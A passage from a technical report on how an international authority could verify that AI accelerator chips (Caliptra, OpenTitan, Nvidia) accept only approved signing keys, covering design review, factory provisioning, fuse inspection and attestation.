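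In a related paper, Møller, Søndergaard and colleagues (2021) reported that their methods covered the rule that signatures must be checked before code runs, but mainly by verifying the order of steps. They could not feasibly check that the hashing and encryption worked. AMD's microcode flaw was in the hashing, so a proof that treated the hash as ideal would have missed it.

Reading the hardware source code exposed a different kind of fault in a function that was supposed to erase a secret key. The function instead combined the key with eight repeated copies of a 32-bit value that the caller supplied. A value of zero would have left the key unchanged.

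Both Aalborg projects used bounded proofs or simplified models. A bounded proof covers only a limited number of steps, so it would miss a circuit that waits a billion clock ticks before opening a hidden route. An unbounded proof holds for all possible executions. lowRISC, the British company that leads OpenTitan's development, has published one for a security-oriented version of OpenTitan's main processor core. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* reports that lowRISC has adapted the proof to the ordinary core. This work is strong evidence about the processor but doesn't cover the surrounding circuits.

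Other researchers have examined the memory that holds OpenTitan's keys, using simulation to track where sensitive data could flow from the fuse controller (*OpenTitan Security Verification*, IEEE Computer Society, 2025). They found a weakness and proposed a fix, and the project issued a patch. Simulation can find leaks but cannot rule them out, because it covers only the situations that someone simulates.

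Every proof also rests on assumptions about the chip's surroundings. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a project that uses AI to write security properties, a proven property suggests that a design meets the requirement "under the stated assumptions". A dishonest designer could exploit this by assuming that the test pin that opens the hidden route is never active. The authority's reviewers should therefore write the assumptions themselves, or at least require a reason for each one.

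The proof also covers only the code it describes, so a ROM patch could invalidate it. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes fuse patches like Caliptra's, which manufacturers could write in the factory or possibly in the field. The proof doesn't rule out physical attacks either, because a well-timed voltage disturbance can make a chip skip a step that its logic requires. OpenTitan's designers guard against this by repeating checks and by storing "true" and "false" as numbers that differ in eight bits, so that one flipped bit can't turn a refusal into an approval.

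Ordinary review remains necessary, and AI has made it cheaper. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to examine three open projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Although these designs had been published and audited, their maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Some of the 64 may be repeats from different scans, and some were absent safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with physical access as well. In a test on 34 known Caliptra bugs, the system found 17 with the better of two models.

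Caliptra's maintainers disagreed on 26 of the 56 findings that more than one of them assessed, mostly over whether a missing safeguard counted as a bug. Rival governments reviewing a design together would probably disagree more, so they should agree on the criteria before the review starts.

### The decoy problem

A chipmaker could build a formally verified root of trust into an accelerator but let something else control the computing units. Baker and colleagues warn that a reviewer would have to confirm that an open root of trust is "functionally incorporated into the rest of the chip" and is not a decoy. Caliptra's passive mode would fail this test, even though it is a legitimate arrangement.

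If a block is sound, changes around it can also create new ways to load firmware. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes building the design into a larger system and adding a boot manager, because the original offered no choice of boot modes. One of the manager's modes lets a developer load firmware through the debug port instead of from flash memory. The signature check still runs in this mode and the purpose was harmless, but someone who had read only the published OpenTitan source would not know the mode existed.

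To exclude a decoy, the rule must apply to every processor on the chip and every circuit that can write to the memory from which a processor reads its instructions. The reviewer must also trace the reset and power lines to confirm that the computing units cannot start without permission from the audited block. This is a large task in a commercial accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that each Nvidia graphics processor has an estimated 10 to 40 small control processors, at least one of which can access everything on the chip. Some of the control processors' security logic appears to be formally verified, but Nvidia's designs are proprietary.

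In a version of flexHEG that Petrie and Aarne describe, data could enter or leave the accelerator only through the guarantee processor. A hidden processor inside the accelerator could still run any computation, but it would have trouble receiving data or sending out results. Reviewers would need to examine the guarantee processor and confirm that no other data path exists, which is a narrower job than examining the whole accelerator.

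### When the designer is under suspicion

Baker and colleagues set out in an appendix how to secure every layer of a computer used for verification. Each layer needs somebody to disclose its design, confirm that the real thing matches, test it for weaknesses and deal with any that turn up. Their options for disclosure and testing are largely the same throughout. Designers could use open-source components, publish their own designs or reveal them under technical protection, or the authority could choose a designer and foundry that it already trusts. Testers could use formal verification on narrow designs, hired attackers and standard test cases. The remaining options depend on the layer:

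| Layer | How to confirm that it matches the disclosed design | What to do about a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including the operating system and the hypervisor that keeps users' programs apart | Secure boot and a secure compiler | Issue a patch or revoke a key |
| Firmware | The software methods plus the hardware ones | Use the software or hardware remedies |
| Hardware | Open and scan a random sample of chips and verify their circuits, oversee manufacturing, or both | Rely on other verification methods, stop using the chip, or revoke a key |

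Baker and colleagues mark all the testing methods and all the ways of confirming hardware as technically ambitious. Checking firmware requires the hardware methods, because malicious firmware could report that it was genuine. The same dependence appears throughout their table. They also say that technical measures can protect a secret design only on equipment that the authority already has another reason to trust.

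Even a perfect design would not help if a distrusted chipmaker could still sign firmware on its own. Baker and colleagues conclude that the authority would need a secure way to revoke that power, and note that key revocation is a common function. Intel's Boot Guard, which had leaked keys and fixed hashes, shows that revocation has to be part of the design from the beginning. Revocation should also take effect before the chip leaves the factory, because otherwise the chipmaker could sign firmware that blocks it. A simpler solution is a chip that never accepts the chipmaker's signature without the authority's.

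### Secret, open, joint or duplicate designs

Chipmakers have good reasons to keep accelerator designs secret, and the decoy problem makes a compromise harder. Petrie and Aarne argue that a separate guarantee processor could be small and simple enough to publish without revealing trade secrets. Their argument is convincing for the processor itself, but reviewers also need to know how it connects to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues think disclosure may do less harm than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs. A company might reply that a thief's partial copy is less damaging than a complete one handed to an international body. The most likely compromise is to publish the root of trust and let a few vetted reviewers inspect its connections at the chipmaker's premises.

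*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares several ways to arrive at a design that rivals would accept. Adapting an existing commercial design would be quick, but manufacturers rush their chips to market and usually plan for attackers weaker than governments. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid some of these problems and mainly need more money. According to the Open Compute Project, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia defined Caliptra together, which sets a precedent for competitors sharing such a design. All four companies are American, however, so their cooperation is weak evidence that Washington and Beijing could do the same.

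An open design can still contain a weakness that looks like an ordinary design choice. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Reviewers could demand a justification for every choice, but a very suspicious state might accept only a new design that it had helped create. In a joint project, each side would have to explain its choices while the others could still insist on alternatives. This would take longer, and the states would have to cooperate closely on security technology before they had a working agreement.

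States that could not cooperate that closely could each supply a processor of their own. Two blocs would build chips to the same specification, and the accelerator would run only if their outputs matched:

Runs(m) ⇒ A(m) and B(m)

Here A(m) and B(m) mean that each bloc's processor has approved the code. A shadow key in A's processor would be useless without one in B's, and a third country could trust the pair as long as it believed that the blocs were not colluding. However, either bloc could stop the accelerator by making its processor withhold approval. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors with a majority vote, so that no single processor could unlock or block the chip, though any two could do both.

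The circuit that compares the outputs would also need protection that both blocs trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They expect duplication to raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent, and think the scheme could still be viable at that cost.

They also suggest using different approaches for different parts, which seems right. Reviewers can check a small digital circuit that somebody else designed, so the cheapest route for the signature check is probably an open design with a hostile international review, and duplicate processors if that doesn't settle the argument. Physical enclosures are harder to analyse mathematically, so they are the better candidate for a new joint design.

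## Writing the authority's key into the chip at the factory

Foundries make wafers with blank fuses, so if a chip stores its root key hash in fuses, somebody has to write the hash into each chip, usually on a test floor that the authority doesn't control. Reviewing the design cannot show whether they wrote the right hash.

Each chip goes through two rounds of testing. In wafer test, a machine called a tester presses fine needles onto the contacts of each die (a single chip still on the wafer) to find the dies that don't work. A packaging house then cuts up the wafer and seals the good dies into packages, and a tester checks the packaged chips in final test. In both rounds, the tester can also write fuses through a test port on the chip. *ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains from the blockchain research company Flashbots, estimates that as many as ten parties may handle a chip between the foundry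 and the buyer.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* gives the steps for turning a blank die into a saleable chip. It describes them as though they all happened at final test, but lets the manufacturer choose when to do them. The guide is only advice, and it doesn't cover how to secure the factory's equipment, which is what the authority would most need to know. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* divides the work between wafer test and final test. OpenTitan's designers assume that neither the foundry nor the test house can keep a secret.

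### From blank die to working chip

A new Caliptra die starts in a life-cycle state called Raw, with every fuse at zero, and does nothing until the tester sends it an unlock code. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025), all chips of one design share this code, and its hash is part of their wiring. The code moves the die into a test state, TestUnlocked, which opens all its test and debug connections. The tester checks the circuits and writes hashes of a set of passwords, called tokens, into fuses. Most later state changes require one of these tokens, and a chip cannot return to an earlier state.

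Manufacturers can lock dies while moving them between sites, as OpenTitan does between wafer test and final test. OpenTitan also gives each die an identification number at wafer test, and the factory can send these numbers and the tokens that unlock the dies to the chipmaker's server in encrypted form. However, the tester sends the tokens to the die unencrypted, so whoever runs the tester can copy them.

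A token then moves the chip into the manufacturing state, Manuf, which shuts off the circuit tests but leaves a debug connection open. The tester writes the hashes of the secure-boot keys and up to eight hashes of the keys that can reopen debug access after sale. CHIPS Alliance divides the fuses into groups called partitions. To lock a partition permanently, the tester has the chip compute a checksum of the partition's contents and write it into fuses too.

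Next, the chip derives its identity from a random device secret. CHIPS Alliance allows the chip to generate the secret, an outside device such as an HSM to supply it, or the chip to combine its own random number with one from outside. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and produces a certificate request containing the public key. It adds an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a particular secret key can compute. The tester passes the request to an HSM on an isolated factory network, which checks the HMAC and signs a certificate for the chip's public key. Another token moves the chip into Prod, the normal state for a chip in use, and the debug connections close.

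The table shows who would usually control each step and how they could misuse it.

| Step | Who holds the equipment | Record left | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock for testing | Foundry or test house | Life-cycle fuses, tester's log | Unlock dies that are missing from the log |
| Write the tokens | Foundry or test house | Token hashes in fuses | Keep copies, or write other tokens |
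| Move to Manuf | Test house | Life-cycle fuses | Skip the step and sell the chip in a test state |
| Write the key hashes | Test house | The fuses and the partition's checksum | Write a different hash, use a spare slot, or leave the partition unlocked |
| Create the device secret | The chip, or the chipmaker's HSM | None outside the chip if it makes its own | Keep a copy of a secret supplied from outside, or give several chips the same one |
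| Request a certificate | Test house, which passes on the request | The request and its HMAC | Substitute a request from another device |
| Sign the certificate | Chipmaker, through its HSM | The certificate and the HSM's log | Obtain certificates for extra chips |
| Close the test functions | Test house | Life-cycle fuses | Put the chip into the repair state instead |

The obvious way to cheat is to write a different hash, but anyone with access to the test port could easily catch this by reading the hash. An operator could not replace it with the right one before an inspection, because each fuse word can be written only once. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* warns that a second write could make the chip useless.

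Skipping a factory step could work better. Caliptra treats a die in the TestUnlocked state as "unprovisioned", so its boot ROM doesn't stop on a wrong vendor key. A die that left the factory in this state would run firmware signed by anybody, even if its fuses held the hash of the authority's key. An operator could also send a die straight from TestUnlocked to the repair state, which opens all the debug connections. This takes only a signal on one pin, whereas a finished chip needs a token. Neither die would have a certificate, but a buyer who only wanted the computing power might not care.

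A second key could also be hidden in a spare key slot. The Caliptra Subsystem, a fuller version of Caliptra that also controls how the rest of the chip starts, has room for 16 vendor key hashes. Each hash commits the chipmaker to a list of 8 or 36 keys, so a chip with all the slots in use could accept between 128 and 576 vendor keys. An inspector who checked only the first slot could miss most of them.

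Chips also shouldn't leave the factory in the Manuf state, where anyone with the right token can reopen debugging without a signature. CHIPS Alliance chose this simpler method because the work takes place in an authorised company's building, but the authority would have no reason to trust that company.

Some evidence of misuse stays in the chip. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, engineers at Google and Microsoft, explain in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* that Caliptra's life-cycle controller is based on OpenTitan's. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, that controller adds one to a counter in fuses before it checks a token, so even failed attempts are counted. An inspector could compare the counter with the factory's log. A count higher than the log explains would mean that somebody had tried to change the chip's state without logging it.

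### Where the authority could take part

Nobody seems to have published a plan for an international body to work on a chip test floor. Baker and colleagues list overseeing manufacturing as one way to verify hardware but don't work out the steps. The roles below are therefore extrapolations, mostly from what chipmakers already do for themselves or their customers.

The authority could sign a file listing its key hash and the required contents of every other key-related fuse. The test house could use the signature to check that nobody had altered the file, but the signature couldn't force anyone to write those values. OpenTitan's published design suggests a way to enforce them. Its chips run factory software only if the software's signature verifies against one of the public keys in the ROM, and nobody can turn this check off. If the ROM contained the authority's key, a chip could refuse any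 fuse-writing program that the authority hadn't signed. In Caliptra, the tester can write fuses directly through the test port, so the designer would have to close that route as well.

A second option is for the authority to run its own HSM on the test floor. Chipmakers already use HSMs in factories they don't trust. OpenTitan's plan puts a server with an HSM on the factory floor and trusts only that machine and the chip under test with secrets. The *User Guide* from the Dutch chipmaker NXP describes a smart card that serves as the HSM when NXP's customers have products made in untrusted factories.

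The root key hash is public, so the authority's HSM wouldn't need to hide it, but the HSM could control the tokens. OpenTitan allows each chip to have different tokens and stores only their hashes in the fuses. The HSM could therefore give the tester the hash of the token for the move from Manuf to Prod, and release the token only after the chip had passed the authority's checks. This scheme is an extrapolation, and an operator could defeat it by writing the hash of a different token. The chip would then reach Prod without the HSM releasing a token, so the authority would have no record of the move. The operator could also sell the chip while it was still in Manuf, where it can run, so the authority would have to treat any Manuf chip outside the factory as a violation.

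Reading the fuses back is the most direct check. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025), the reader writes an address to the fuse controller, sends a read command, waits for it to finish, and collects 32 or 64 bits. The 16 vendor hashes take up 768 bytes, or at most 192 reads, so the authority could check every chip instead of a sample. OpenTitan's *Manufacturing Firmware* has the factory write ordinary settings before most of the device secrets, and Caliptra's sequence also writes the key hashes before the device secret. The authority could read the hashes before the factory writes the device secret, and reject a chip with the wrong hashes before it had an identity.

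The authority should read the fuses again after the factory locks them, because an operator could fill a blank slot between the first reading and the lock. The second reading should include the partition checksums and the life-cycle state. The authority should use its own reader, since a dishonest test house could replay the values from a good chip. Even then, the values come through the chip's own fuse controller. If the designer built it to report the expected hash whatever the fuses contained, only a design review or a physical inspection could reveal this.

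The authority could also countersign each chip's certificate, which would give it a list of every chip that had passed. Trippel and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a chipmaker that builds for a single customer sends the certificate requests to that customer, who signs the certificates when the chips arrive. The authority could take the customer's place, and each chip would then leave the factory with a device secret but no certificate. Or it could add its own certificate to the chipmaker's, since Caliptra allows an owner's certificate authority to endorse the same identity key.

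A certificate is only as reliable as the request it is based on. CHIPS Alliance warns that in the first version of Caliptra, an attacker in the supply chain could replace the chip's request with their own. The HMAC is meant to prevent this, but if all chips of one model shared the HMAC key, someone could take one chip apart, extract the key and forge requests. CHIPS Alliance advises treating any secret built into every chip as having low value, dropping to zero within several quarters, because the loss of one chip wouldn't cause alarm.

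Flashbots rejects device secrets supplied from outside the chip because whoever generates one can keep a copy. If the chip generates its own, the authority has to trust a random number generator that the chipmaker designed. Combining a number from the authority with one generated by the chip would suit parties that distrust each other, because nobody could reproduce the secret without knowing both.

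Inspectors on the test floor could watch which lots go into which machines and check that nobody removes trays of dies, but they couldn't see which bits the tester wrote. Before each lot, they could compare the test program's hash with that of the approved version. However, engineers probably revise these programs often, and someone would have to review every revision.

All these checks apply only to chips that somebody presents for checking, so the authority also needs to account for the rest. A die that failed its tests may still be useful. Chipmakers often sell accelerators with some faulty computing units switched off, and a rejected die with blank fuses could become a working accelerator with somebody else's key. The authority would want every lot to satisfy:

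dies printed = chips sold + failed dies + dies destroyed in inspection + dies in stock

Suppose a foundry prints 100 wafers with 60 dies each, and the records show 4,100 chips sold, 1,650 failures, 200 dies destroyed by inspectors and none in stock. Fifty of the 6,000 dies are missing. At that rate, more than 8,000 dies would be missing from a run of a million, enough for a large computing cluster.

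Caliptra's Scrap state would help with chips that fail. Anyone who can apply the right signal to a chip can put it into this state without a token. The chip then stops working permanently, except for the port that reports its life-cycle state, so an inspector can confirm that it is dead. Dies too damaged to respond would have to be crushed in front of a witness. OpenTitan's plan includes an online registry of the certificates issued to finished chips, which could supply the count of those chips. Neither project has published a model for reconciling whole lots in this way, with an outside body checking the totals.

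### Masks or fuses for the authority's key

If the authority's key were part of the pattern that the masks print on the chip, the test house could not write the wrong key. The choice between masks and fuses also affects what happens after a mistake or a leak.

| | Key in the masks | Key hash in fuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a change | At least one new mask, then a wait of months for new wafers | A new value in the test program |
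| Replacement after a leak | Impossible in finished chips, unless the masks include reserve keys | Easy in chips that the factory hasn't yet written, but possible in sold chips only if a slot is open |
| Variation between chips | None among chips from the same masks | Any chip can differ from the next |
| Inspection | Open a few chips, and check that the foundry used the same masks throughout | Read every chip electrically, and open some to confirm that the readings are true |

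Masks look like a better choice than fuses for the authority's key. Every chip should have the same key, so the flexibility of fuses has little value. The few firms that could change a mask are also easier to watch than everyone who might write a fuse.

A leaked key would do less lasting harm if the designer printed the hash of a list of keys, like Caliptra's vendor hash, and added fuses that can revoke any key on the list but can't add new ones. The authority would use one key and keep the others in reserve. For one of its signature schemes, CHIPS Alliance recommends generating keys in several HSMs in different parts of the world. If the authority did the same with its reserve keys, a thief who broke into one site would not get them all.

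The chipmaker could still keep its own keys in fuses, where it can replace them more cheaply. As long as the circuits required both signatures, a mistake or fraud involving the chipmaker's keys would not remove the authority's veto.

Patches stored in fuses could still override a key check in the boot ROM, and OpenTitan lets manufacturers write them in the factory even after provisioning. The authority would have to wait until the last patch is written and include the patch fuses in its reading. Comparing the authority's key in a fixed circuit that patches cannot alter would be safer still.

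Flashbots notes that blown fuses are relatively large, which makes secrets stored in them harder to protect from physical attack. A root key hash isn't secret, so the fuses' size is an advantage for inspectors, because it would help a laboratory confirm an electrical reading under a microscope.

### Fuses that stay open after sale

A factory check shows which keys a chip accepts on the day of the check. Let K₀ be that set of keys, A(t) the keys that somebody has added by a later time t, and R(t) the keys that somebody has revoked. The chip then accepts:

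K(t) = (K₀ ∪ A(t)) ∖ R(t)

If any key slot is still writable when the chip leaves the factory, someone could add a second key in the owner's data centre that no inspector has seen, even though the chip passed every factory test.

Caliptra leaves some fuses writable so that owners can replace or retire keys, as Trippel and colleagues explain, but CHIPS Alliance's documents differ on which ones. The core specification allows owners to write the owner key hash in the field, although its fuse map is marked as needing an update. The hardware specification has the factory write the first vendor hash but allows the other 15 to be written there or in the field. The provisioning guide assigns the owner hash and all 16 vendor hashes to the factory. An inspector therefore can't tell which slots are closed just from knowing that a chip uses Caliptra, and has to check the locks on each chip model.

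Locking only some of the slots may not be possible either. In the guide's fuse map, the owner hash shares a partition with vendor hashes 1 to 15, and a partition can only be locked as a whole, so a chipmaker that left the owner hash unlocked for its customers would also leave those 15 vendor slots unlocked. Chipmakers can change this part of the map, so the authority could require them to give the owner hash its own partition.

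Caliptra has some protection against hashes being added later. When it finds a valid vendor hash at start-up, it locks that slot and all higher-numbered slots until the next full restart. Anyone adding a hash to those slots has to do it in the first moments of start-up, through what CHIPS Alliance calls "a valid request". The ROM of a separate control processor would handle the request, and the chipmaker decides what that ROM contains. The authority would therefore have to review the ROM and the table that determines which parts of the chip can write to which fuses.

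The same fuse map reserves 1,024 bytes for the chipmaker's own use, which the factory or a later owner can write in the Prod state. The map doesn't show what those bytes do, so the chipmaker would have to explain them, and the design review would have to confirm that none of them could affect a signature check.

The simplest solution is for the test house to fill every unused key slot with a fixed pattern, such as all ones, and lock the partition before the chip leaves the factory. Nobody could construct a list of keys whose hash matches that pattern, so the slots would be useless. The authority could also require chips to end in ProdEnd, a state like Prod except that the chip can never enter the repair state.

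Both measures have drawbacks. The chipmaker could no longer put a returned chip into the repair state to find out why it failed. Neither the chipmaker nor the owner could add a replacement key after a leak, so the reserve keys would have to last for the life of the chip. The eight debug hashes would still work in ProdEnd, so the authority would have to control those keys or have the factory fill their slots too.

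## What a new chip can prove when it first starts

An inspector who was never on the test floor can still check a finished chip by switching it on. In attestation, the chip signs a statement of its own settings and firmware. In behavioural tests, the inspector tries to load firmware that the chip should run and firmware that it should refuse. Both checks are fast enough to use on every chip. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra takes less than 200 milliseconds to start and create its identity keys, so a million chips would need at most about 56 hours of start-up time in total.

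### One round of attestation

Engineers call the party that wants the evidence the verifier. It could be the authority's server, or a laptop that an inspector has connected to the chip. One round has four steps:

1. The verifier generates a random number that nobody has used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The root of trust has already measured the chip during start-up, which means that it hashed each piece of firmware before running it and recorded settings such as the life-cycle state.
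3. The chip signs the nonce with a private key that depends on those measurements, and returns the signature with a set of certificates.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to a root that it already trusts, and compares the measurements with the approved ones.

The nonce stops an owner from replaying an old report. It doesn't show that the chip being tested is the one that answered, because an owner could pass the challenge to a different, compliant chip. Each chip has its own certificate, so the verifier can check whether the same chip answered twice. An inspector who connects to the chip directly avoids most of this problem.

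### Building the settings into the key

Caliptra and OpenTitan both use DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* describes one detailed version. It starts from the chip's device secret, or UDS, which must have at least 256 bits. At every start, the chip mixes the UDS with a hash of five inputs to produce a new secret, the CDI:

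CDI = KDF(UDS, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ keys ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

The sign ‖ means "joined to". KDF is a key-derivation function, which turns a secret and some other data into a new secret and can't be reversed. "Code" is a hash of the firmware about to run. "Keys" is a hash that represents the keys trusted to approve firmware. "Mode" is 0 for a chip that isn't fully configured, 1 for normal operation, 2 for debug and 3 for recovery. "Hidden" is an optional extra value that never appears in a certificate.

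The chip derives one key pair from the UDS and another from the CDI. It uses the UDS private key to sign a certificate that contains the CDI public key and the inputs, except the hidden one. It then destroys the UDS private key and blocks access to the UDS until the next start. The firmware receives only the CDI and the certificate, and repeats the calculation for the next piece of firmware with the CDI in place of the UDS. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the keys derived from that point on, so the altered firmware can't sign with the original's keys.

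Pigweed's rule for the "keys" input suits an authority well because the input must represent every key a chip can choose between at start-up. If the chip doesn't check firmware signatures, the input must be 64 zero bytes, which a verifier would notice at once.

### What Caliptra and OpenTitan sign

The authority would want the signed statement to include the hash of the secure-boot keys, the debug state and the life-cycle state. Caliptra signs all three. Its certificate chain starts with the chip's factory identity, followed by an identity that the owner can renew, the first piece of changeable firmware, the main firmware and finally the key that signs the nonce. The certificate for the first changeable firmware has separate flags that show whether the chip is unprovisioned, still in the manufacturing state or open to debugging. It also has a single hash of settings that include the life-cycle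 state, the debug lock, the vendor key hash, the owner key hash and whether the protection against old firmware is switched off.

Because the key hashes are inside a combined hash, a verifier can confirm them but not read them. It has to calculate the result that the approved settings would give and check whether the certificate matches. If the two differ, the combined hash alone won't show which setting is wrong.

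The documents also differ on what the chip measures. The main specification lists the "vendor public key hash", which would cover the whole list of permitted keys. CHIPS Alliance's description of the boot ROM instead lists the manufacturer key used to verify the firmware, which would show only the key in use. The authority would have to check the published code to see which is correct. Neither document's list of measurements includes the hashes of the eight possible debug-unlock keys, so an attestation report can show that debug access is closed without showing who could open it.

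Caliptra can replace its firmware without restarting, so it also keeps a running total, T, of everything it has loaded since the last full restart. For each new measurement m:

T_new = H(T_old ‖ m)

A verifier with a log of the updates can recompute the total, and nobody can remove an entry from the log without causing a mismatch. This would expose a chip that had briefly run a bad firmware version and then switched back. The evidence is weaker outside Caliptra, because in passive mode Caliptra signs whatever measurements the host chip's ROM passes to it.

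OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a chip that derives its factory identity from a secret in one-time programmable memory, its life-cycle and debug states, a hash of its ROM and a hash of the programmable memory's contents. If somebody writes a different root key to that memory, the chip derives a different identity, which no longer matches its factory certificate. This works only if the memory hash covers the key slots, which reviewers can check in the published code. The certificate in OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* contains the operating mode and hashes of the early boot code but has no field for the root keys. A verifier could therefore detect that the keys had changed since manufacture but could not read them from the certificate.

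### What Nvidia's accelerators report

Nvidia's data-centre accelerators also have attestation, which customers use to check a rented chip before sending it confidential data. Much of the design is secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it works on an H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. They found that a small security processor starts early and accepts only Nvidia-signed firmware for the processor that manages the chip. The factory burns an identity key into each chip's fuses, and the chip signs its attestation reports with another key derived from a hierarchy of identities in the silicon.

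An Nvidia conference talk and Nvidia's patents give different accounts of which of two internal processors produces the report. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted area, but it would matter to an authority that had to review the circuits.

A customer can send the chip's report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, a cloud service that compares it with reference values and returns a signed verdict. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verdict can contain:

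- whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled;
- whether the measurements match the reference values and the nonce matches the one sent;
- whether the certificates are valid;
- the chip's model, unique identifier and firmware versions.

The list doesn't identify the root key or give the chip's life-cycle state. "Secure boot: true" means that the chip checks signatures, which a chip with a hidden second key would also do.

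A chip's signed report may contain more evidence than the verdict based on it. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explained that the chip signs measurements of its fuses, its built-in firmware and the firmware that the driver loads, but doesn't measure the driver itself.

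Nvidia sometimes fixes a chip by blowing fuses that permanently switch off faulty memory channels. This changed the chip's measurements, and attestation failed until customers installed a newer driver that recognised the change. A second key written into fuses might also show up, if the measurements cover those fuses. But Nvidia decides which fuse settings are legitimate, and outsiders have little basis for disagreeing.

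Verifiers don't have to use the cloud service, because anyone can download the reference values by following a wiki page from the IETF, the internet standards body. But Nvidia signs those values, and a hash doesn't reveal what the firmware does. With an open design such as Caliptra, the authority could compile the approved firmware itself and calculate the expected hash.

Newer chips and outside services also depend on the manufacturer's keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes certificates that still lead to the manufacturer's root of trust, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists trust in the vendor's keys as a requirement. Intel runs a separate verification service for its own processors, but Nvidia's service checks the accelerator.

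An authority would need to ask for the root key hash to be added to the report while the chip's architecture is still open, even if the change looks minor. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, that hardware security features take years to develop and that buyers have to engage chipmakers at that stage.

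### The circularity

Attestation, which Nvidia describes as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified, is independent of the data-centre operator but not of Nvidia.

The same difficulty would arise with any chipmaker. Suppose a chip signs a report that it contains only the declared keys. The verifier can be sure that the holder of the chip's private key signed it. To conclude that the report is true, the verifier must also believe that hardware with this private key signs only true reports. The evidence for that belief is a certificate from the chipmaker, which designed the hardware and whose honesty is in doubt, so the reasoning is circular.

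The argument doesn't make attestation useless. If the chipmaker is honest, attestation protects the authority from a careless test house, a dishonest distributor or an owner who has altered the firmware, because none of them designed the circuit that does the measuring. If the chipmaker is the suspect, each link needs support from somewhere else:

| Link | How a dishonest chipmaker could break it | Whether the authority's countersignature helps |
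|---|---|---|
| The circuits measure the settings | Build them to report the declared key hash whatever keys the chip accepts | No |
| The device key signs the measurements | Keep a copy of the device secret and sign false reports elsewhere | Only if the chipmaker cannot know the whole secret |
| A certificate ties the key to a genuine chip | Certify a key that belongs to an uninspected chip or to software imitating one | Yes |
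| The verifier compares the measurements with reference values | Add a reference value for a secret firmware version | No, but the authority can keep its own list |

### What the countersignature adds

If the authority countersigned each chip's certificate at the factory, the verifier could trace it to the authority's root instead of the chipmaker's. The chipmaker could no longer create valid identities on its own, and a chip that had bypassed the authority's factory checks would fail its first attestation.

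On a chip that worked like OpenTitan, the countersignature would also help detect later changes to the fuses. The authority would read the root keys at the factory, check them, and certify the identity that the chip derived from them. If somebody later changed a fuse that the identity depended on, the chip would lose that identity. This would also happen after a permitted change, so the authority would have to issue a new certificate each time. OpenTitan also allows each chip to sign its own identity certificate, which verifiers look up in a registry of known devices. The authority could run that registry.

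The countersignature shows that a particular key belonged to a chip that passed the factory checks. It can't guarantee that the chip's report is true, because the chipmaker's circuits still determine the values that the key signs. If somebody used a copied device secret to impersonate the chip, the authority's certificate would be valid for the impostor too.

Caliptra partly protects against a copied factory secret by letting the owner write fresh random data into reserved fuses after delivery. The chip mixes this data into a new identity, which someone who copied the secret earlier can't imitate without reading the new data. Because the owner may also be a suspect, an authority could have its inspectors write the data when the chip first starts. This would not help if the chipmaker had built in a way to read the fuses.

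Attestation can also fail on honestly designed chips. MacDonald and colleagues note that a flaw in a root of trust can let an attacker forge attestation evidence. Researchers have published physical attacks that extract the secrets attestation depends on, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

### Offering the chip good and bad firmware

Behavioural tests avoid some of the circularity because the tester watches what the chip does. If the chip runs firmware that carries the authority's signature and rejects the same firmware without it, it must be checking that signature. This is better evidence that the authority's key is present than a fuse reading supplied by the chip.

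Accepting the authority's firmware proves little by itself, because a chip that accepts any firmware would do the same. Testers also need to check that the chip refuses firmware that is unsigned, wrongly signed or altered. If the authority has a veto, the chip should also refuse firmware that has the chipmaker's valid signature but not the authority's. The chipmaker would have to cooperate in that test by signing the file.

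If the chip follows Caliptra's pattern, it could require four signatures: an elliptic-curve one and a quantum-resistant one from the chipmaker, and the same two from the authority. Each signature can be valid or invalid, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the chip should accept only the one in which all four are valid. Testing all 16 would expose a design mistake that let one signature stand in for another.

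The tester should also cover every way in which the chip can load or restart firmware. When Caliptra replaces its firmware without a full restart, it checks the new firmware and requires the same signing keys as before. After a "warm" restart, which keeps the contents of memory, it doesn't check the firmware again. It relies on a lock that keeps anyone from changing the code in the meantime, so the tester should try to change the code. The tester should then offer an old version that the authority once signed but has since replaced because of a security hole. Caliptra rejects the old version if its version number is below a counter in fuses, unless the manufacturer has disabled that protection.

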